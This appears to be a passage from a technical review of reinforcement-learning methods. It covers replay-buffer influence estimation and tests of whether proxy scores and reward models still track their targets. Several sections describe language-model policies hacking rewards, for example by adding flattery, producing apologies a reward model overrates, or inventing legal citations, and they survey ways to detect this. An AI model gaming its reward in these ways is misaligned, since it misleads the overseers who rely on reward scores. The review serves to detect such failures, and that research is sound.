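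Both filtering methods use first-order approximations, which are most accurate when removing a record changes the policy only slightly. Their formulas also describe plain gradient descent, but several of the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter.

### Deleting experience from a replay buffer

PPO discards its buffer after each round, but many other agents reuse records for most of their training. For these agents, Hiraoka and colleagues' method, PIToD, estimates a record's influence without gradients or retraining. *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (2023) describes an earlier version. PIToD assigns each record a random mask that switches off about half of the network's parameters, and trains only the other half on that record. To estimate the record's influence, it reverses the mask and tests the half that never trained on the record.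 In practice, each mask covers a group of 5,000 records. Computing all the estimates for the humanoid task took about 1.6 days.

Hiraoka and colleagues first checked whether the half that had trained on a record fitted it better than the other half. The value estimates passed this check for more than 90% of records in four robot tasks. The policy passed the corresponding check for more than 70% of records in Hopper and more than 90% in Humanoid, compared with 50% expected by chance. These results show that the masks separate the direct effects of training, but not that the method predicts how the return would change after retraining.

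The researchers then looked for the group whose removal would raise the return most, and switched to the half of the policy that had not trained on it. In the two worst of ten Hopper runs, this raised the average return from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Returns in Walker2d also improved. Some of the harmful records showed the robot stumbling or falling. In Humanoid, removing the group that most harmed the value estimates reduced their relative error from about 30 to about 20, and older records tended to do the most harm.

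The Hopper improvement is large, but it may not come entirely from removing bad data. By the end of a run there could be about 125 groups, and the method picks the best of that many half-networks. Some of these might outperform the full network by chance, whatever data they had trained on. Testing the same number of random masks that don't correspond to any group would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best of many half-networks.

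Reversing a mask also can't undo a record's indirect effects. The record may have changed the learning targets for other records, or led the agent to collect different data, and those changes remain in the half that never trained on it. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that this half is free of the record's influence, but their proof assumes that the record dominates the other half and that all other records have a negligible effect there. This can hold only loosely, because with random masks about half of all groups train any given parameter.

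### Influence and the TD error

Hu and colleagues compared their influence method, IIF, with sampling by TD error. They ranked the records in each PPO buffer by absolute TD error and sampled them with the rank-based rule of prioritised replay, at α = 0.6. In FrozenLake, this learned almost as fast as IIF. In LunarLander, it learned more slowly than standard PPO and varied more between runs. They suggest that large TD errors mark useful records in small, simple environments, but that in harder tasks the errors contain more noise from the value estimates, and PPO's small buffers make this noise worse.

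Their finding about misleading advantages suggests a more specific reason. PPO usually calculates a step's advantage as a weighted sum of the TD errors from that step onwards. If the agent overrates the state that follows a bad action, the record of that action can have both a large TD error and a falsely positive advantage. Sampling that favours large TD errors would then train the policy most often on a record that makes the bad action more likely.

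This experiment compares training results, so it doesn't show how closely TD error and influence agree for individual records. IIF also discards records, whereas the TD-error sampler only changes how often PPO uses them. Hiraoka and colleagues and Liu and colleagues discuss prioritised replay as related work but don't include it in their main experiments. No one appears to have directly measured the correlation between absolute TD error and leave-one-out influence in a replay buffer. PIToD could give a rough estimate, but with groups of 5,000 transitions it would compare average errors and could miss a few very useful or very harmful transitions within a group.

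## Tests of whether a proxy still tracks its target

To test a proxy, researchers need an independent measure of its target. This can be an influence estimate for data-selection scores or a gold measure for reward models. Some of the tests in this section come from published studies, while others combine published ideas and appear to be untried.

### Correlation among the top-scored items

An obvious test is to correlate a score with learning gain across the whole buffer. This can miss the failures that matter most, because a sampler draws mainly from the top of the ranking. Suppose ten transitions, listed from lowest score to highest, have gain ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 9, 8 and 7, where 10 is the largest gain. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 20, so the rank correlation is

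1 − 6 × 20 / (10 × 99) = 0.88

Among the four top-scored transitions, however, it is −1. The harm depends on how strictly the sampler selects.

| Top-scored transitions kept | Average gain rank |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 7 |

Keeping four transitions is best because those four are the most useful. Keeping fewer loses part of the benefit, although even the single top-scored transition beats a random one.

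A better test compares the average gain in successive bands of the score, such as the top half, the top tenth and the top hundredth. If the average gain falls towards the top, that is evidence against the proxy, but a weaker correlation there is not, because it also occurs with a good proxy. For example, if score and gain follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation is only 0.48 within the top tenth and 0.38 within the top hundredth, yet the average gain keeps rising. Each band also needs many items, because a few items can show a strong correlation by chance. Four items in random order have a rank correlation of −1 one time in 24.

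The main difficulty is measuring the gain. In a small environment with known values, researchers can compute how much each update reduces the value error. Elsewhere they need influence estimates, which take a lot of computation and are often imprecise. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a replay buffer.

### Repeating the comparison during training

A score can track learning gain early in training and stop tracking it later, as the TD error does when noise makes up a growing share of the error. The comparison therefore needs repeating with the current network and buffer. Published versions of this idea come from reward training.

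*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, computes the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below suggests over-optimisation. The paper also defines a "regret gap":

gap = (rise in proxy reward) − c × (rise in true reward)

The constant c is the slope of proxy reward against true reward over the first tenth of training, when the method assumes the two move together.

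The correlation and the gap can give conflicting results. Suppose three answers have true and proxy rewards of 2, 3 and 4. Later, the policy adds flattery to every answer, so the true rewards fall to 1, 2 and 3 while the proxy rewards rise to 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is still 1, but with c = 1 the gap is 3 + 1 = 4. Noise in the measured true reward makes c too small, so a gap can also open in a healthy run. Both measures require true rewards for sampled outputs throughout training.

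Wang and colleagues used two signals to identify when reward hacking began in their experiments with planted flaws: the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards, and how often the highest-scoring outputs contained the planted feature. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, they found the first step at which both smoothed signals passed their thresholds, then took the most common step across the pairs. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms from a noisy reward gap, but researchers can measure the second signal only if they already know which flaw to look for.

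### Injecting noise

Researchers can test whether noise, rather than learning progress, is raising a score by adding random rewards to some states and recording which states the sampler selects. The noise should average zero so that the correct values and the best policy stay the same. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues ran tests of this kind in a noisy bandit and a gridworld, and Panahi and colleagues used a noisy chain.

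For example, suppose a tenth of the transitions in a buffer have noisy rewards and the agent has already learned their average values. All other transitions have an absolute TD error of 0.2. At α = 1, prioritised replay would distribute its draws as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share of draws from the noisy tenth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |

If the share of samples still rises with the noise after the agent has learned the averages, that counts against the score. Before then, some extra sampling is reasonable because a noisy average takes more samples to estimate. An oracle that knows the true averages, like the one in the bandit, helps to tell the two cases apart.

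The test should also vary how wrong the agent's initial estimates are. The bandit's arms all had the same average, so every estimate started equally far from the truth. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues had to vary the averages to show that UPER's distance term improves on ensemble disagreement alone.

Learning curves alone may not show what a sampler is doing, so Panahi and colleagues mapped the probability of updating each state over time. With a table of values, simple prioritisation started at the rewarding transition and spread backwards, as intended. With a neural network, the standard algorithm and expected PER also favoured scattered states, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Performance still needs measuring, because importance weights can protect an agent whose sampler follows noise. Testing each noise level takes only a few extra runs, but it requires control over the rewards,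 which usually means a simulator.

### Raising the selection pressure in steps

A pressure sweep increases selection pressure in steps and records the proxy and the target at each one. For prioritised replay, this means raising α from 0 to beyond the value the agent will use. The score fails the test if performance peaks and then falls while the average score of the sampled transitions keeps rising. If performance only levels off, more pressure doesn't help, but it does no harm.

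Raising α also makes updates larger and, without full importance weighting, changes the loss that training minimises. Researchers should therefore hold the correction β fixed and tune the step size separately for each α. Otherwise, a drop in performance caused by oversized updates could be mistaken for a failure of the score. With six values of α, seven step sizes and 30 runs of each combination, a sweep takes 1,260 runs per task.

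Best-of-n sampling is much cheaper to test, because one set of answers covers the whole sweep. Rank N answers to a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If someone picks n of them at random, the probability that answer i has the highest score is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for each n. If the ten items from the first example were answers and their gain ranks were gold scores, the results would be:

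| n | Expected gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 |

A sweep that stopped at n = 4 would show only improvement.

### Comparing with tuned uniform replay

A score that tracks learning gain may still not be worth using if uniform replay learns just as fast. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend comparing methods by first trying the same number of settings for each, then running the best setting of each with new random seeds, which determine the chance events in a run.

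A comparison is fairer when each method is tuned over the same number of settings, because every extra setting tried is another chance to get lucky. According to Panahi and colleagues, prioritised replay has six more hyperparameters than uniform replay. Suppose seven step sizes are equally good and a researcher tests each with three runs. The best average will overstate the method's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations of a single run. With 30 runs each, the overstatement shrinks to about 0.25, and rerunning the chosen step size with new seeds removes it. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) warns against reporting results from the tuning seeds for a new method and from new seeds for its rivals.

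The baseline needs tuning too. In a LunarLander example from Patterson and colleagues, a simple new agent appeared much better than a DQN agent that used settings from another environment. The DQN agent's performance improved greatly once they tuned it for LunarLander.

A small number of runs can miss rare failures. In PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5% of DQN runs performed very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these, in which case DQN looks better and more consistent than it is. Patterson and colleagues needed about 30 runs to estimate DQN's average performance accurately. They also caution against using the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs, when the failures are of interest. The same caution applies to tests of a proxy, because a misleading score may cause performance to collapse in only a few runs.

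With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction, compared with 0.7 for ten runs and 0.2 for 100. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds. By the usual normal approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 63 runs per method. Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce this number because some of the chance variation cancels.

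Patterson and colleagues also suggest adding random and oracle baselines for context. A random baseline for replay could shuffle the priorities among the transitions, so that sampling stays just as uneven but the priorities carry no information about which transitions are useful. If the real priorities did no better than the shuffled ones, the ranking would be adding nothing. No one appears to have tried this control.

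The two-stage comparison by Panahi and colleagues took 310 runs for each method on each task, which is feasible for CartPole but not for the full set of Atari games.

### Scoring outputs with a gold measure

The most direct test of a reward model is to save copies of the policy as its KL divergence from the starting policy grows, then score their outputs with a gold measure not used in training. This measure can be human judgement or, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a separate reward model.

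*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why the usual training charts can't replace this test. The proxy reward rises because the policy is maximising it, and the KL divergence stays within its limit, so both look healthy while quality declines. According to the paper, developers often skip the gold evaluation or run it only on the final version.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between proxy and gold scores as the measure of over-optimisation. Under regressional Goodhart, this gap widens while the gold score is still rising, so a growing gap doesn't prove harm. A drop in the gold score from one checkpoint to the next is better evidence that training has gone too far.

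Small declines take many comparisons to detect. A developer needs about 780 independent comparisons for each copy to have an 80% chance of telling a 55% win rate from an even match. The gold measure must also make different mistakes from the proxy, so the two should not share pretraining. If the gold model misses the same flaws as the proxy, both scores will rise together as the policy exploits those flaws.

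### Measuring the distance between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proposed a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy. This is difficult because rewards with very different numbers can favour the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policies are best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted return, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the policy can't affect.

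Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes the shaping by calculating

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the average E is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The table shows an example with two states, X and Y, and no choice of action. The original reward is 1 for arriving in Y. The shaped version uses Φ(X) = 0, Φ(Y) = 10 and γ = 0.9.

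| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | C for either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.71 before this step and 1 after it. EPIC converts the final correlation ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The result depends on which transitions the comparison covers. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze with a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert or a mixture of the two, and the true return of a policy trained on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward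 had a true return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When the transitions came from the random policy or the expert, Mirage looked closest to the true reward, because neither policy often went near the deceptive spot. The mixture went there often enough to reveal the problem. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box test of a reward can predict behaviour only on the transitions it samples.

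They also prove an upper limit on regret, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is the largest factor by which the best policies visit a transition more often than the test does. The limit is loose in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1, a size of 0.5, K = 10 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 still allows a regret of 80 out of a possible 100.

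Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Unlike EPIC, these distances use the environment's dynamics. One version replaces each reward with

average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V is the value function of a fixed policy, such as a random one. This average is the advantage of action a under that policy. The method then rescales the results and measures how far apart they are.

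A small STARC distance limits how much true return a policy change can lose if the proxy rates the change as neutral or better, and a large distance guarantees that some such change would lose a lot. EPIC provides neither guarantee when this loss, called regret, is measured relative to the range of possible returns. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated with actual regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

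Estimates of the distance between two rewards can be far too high when they are computed from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, with 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. Such estimates can be used to compare candidate rewards, but not to judge one against a fixed pass mark.

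Missing data causes further errors. In a 10 × 10 grid, an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more conceivable transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC becomes unreliable when most transitions are missing, and that computing the value function for STARC can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. Their alternative, SRRD, changes the averages in EPIC's first step to cope with missing transitions. In their experiments, it was better at recognising rewards that came from the same agent.

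All these distances require a true reward, or a trusted substitute, for the sampled transitions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them mainly for data sets that include such a reward. For a language model with one score per answer, the STARC formula amounts to subtracting the average score for the prompt. This is easy to calculate, but any sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so a reward model could contain many undetected Mirages.

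### Warning signs without a gold measure

A test without gold scores would be far cheaper, but the evidence for such tests is weak. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping over-optimised runs early. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the over-optimised runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. If one run in ten were over-optimised, this rule would make 38 correct stops and 222 false ones in 1,000 runs. The paper's own method, which uses separate evaluation results, stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct.

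Other methods examine the networks' internal workings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that gave high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. Its hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, differed significantly between over-optimised answers and others. The paper's method, R2M, gives the reward model these states so that it can adapt as the policy changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also aims to detect reward hacking, using a reward model based on information theory.

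A difference in hidden states is a promising signal, but developers still need gold scores. To set an alarm threshold and estimate the false-alarm rate, they need examples already known to be over-optimised. A new exploit might also affect the hidden states differently from the exploits in those examples.

Simple checks of the output can catch some exploits. *Better Call Reward* measures how many legal citations have a plausible volume, year and page number. It describes this as at best a fast filter before a database search, because an invented citation can pass. Simple checks like this could select suspicious outputs for gold scoring. Developers would still need to score some random outputs, or exploits that pass the checks would go unnoticed.

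### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict death after a heart attack. But patients who took the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

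In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. Researchers usually state them as four conditions:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

In reward training, the treatment corresponds to optimisation, the surrogate to the proxy score and the true outcome to the gold score. One way to test the last condition is to collect answers to the same prompts from the policy before and after training, then compare the gold scores of answers with equal proxy scores. If answers with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 2 before training and 0.5 afterwards, the policy has learned to get the same proxy score with worse answers. Nobody appears to have tried this test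 on reward models.

Comparing the two policies' answers at equal proxy scores would miss harm caused purely by selection. Best-of-n chooses answers only by their proxy scores, so its answers at any score are as good on average as the starting policy's answers at that score. But if the highest scores belong to mediocre answers, strict selection still does harm, as in the ten-item example. Comparing average gold scores across bands of the proxy score would reveal this harm. The equal-score comparison also needs the two policies' scores to overlap, but after heavy training the new policy's scores may exceed almost all of the starting policy's.

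### Limits of these tests

A check becomes a proxy once developers use it to make choices. Suppose 20 versions of a policy are equally good and the gold measurement of each has a standard error of 0.1. The version with the highest measurement will, on average, look about 0.19 better than it really is. Retraining until a model passes the check is riskier. If a check misses a certain flaw 20% of the time and every retrained model has that flaw, at least one of five models has a 67% chance of passing.

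*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) adds random gold checks to the training reward and finds that frequent checks reduce the proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support. This may improve the policy, but the policy then optimises the gold measure too, so that measure no longer provides independent evidence. Developers need another measure that they don't use for training, deciding when to stop or choosing settings.

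Passing a test at low optimization pressure is also weak evidence that a proxy will track its target at high pressure, because of extremal Goodhart. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers exploits a flaw that earns the highest proxy score. A test on 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including such an answer. Best-of-10,000 would select one for 63% of prompts, and reinforcement learning could make them common. A test should therefore cover the values of α, n or KL divergence that the final system will use, and the range tested should be reported with the results.
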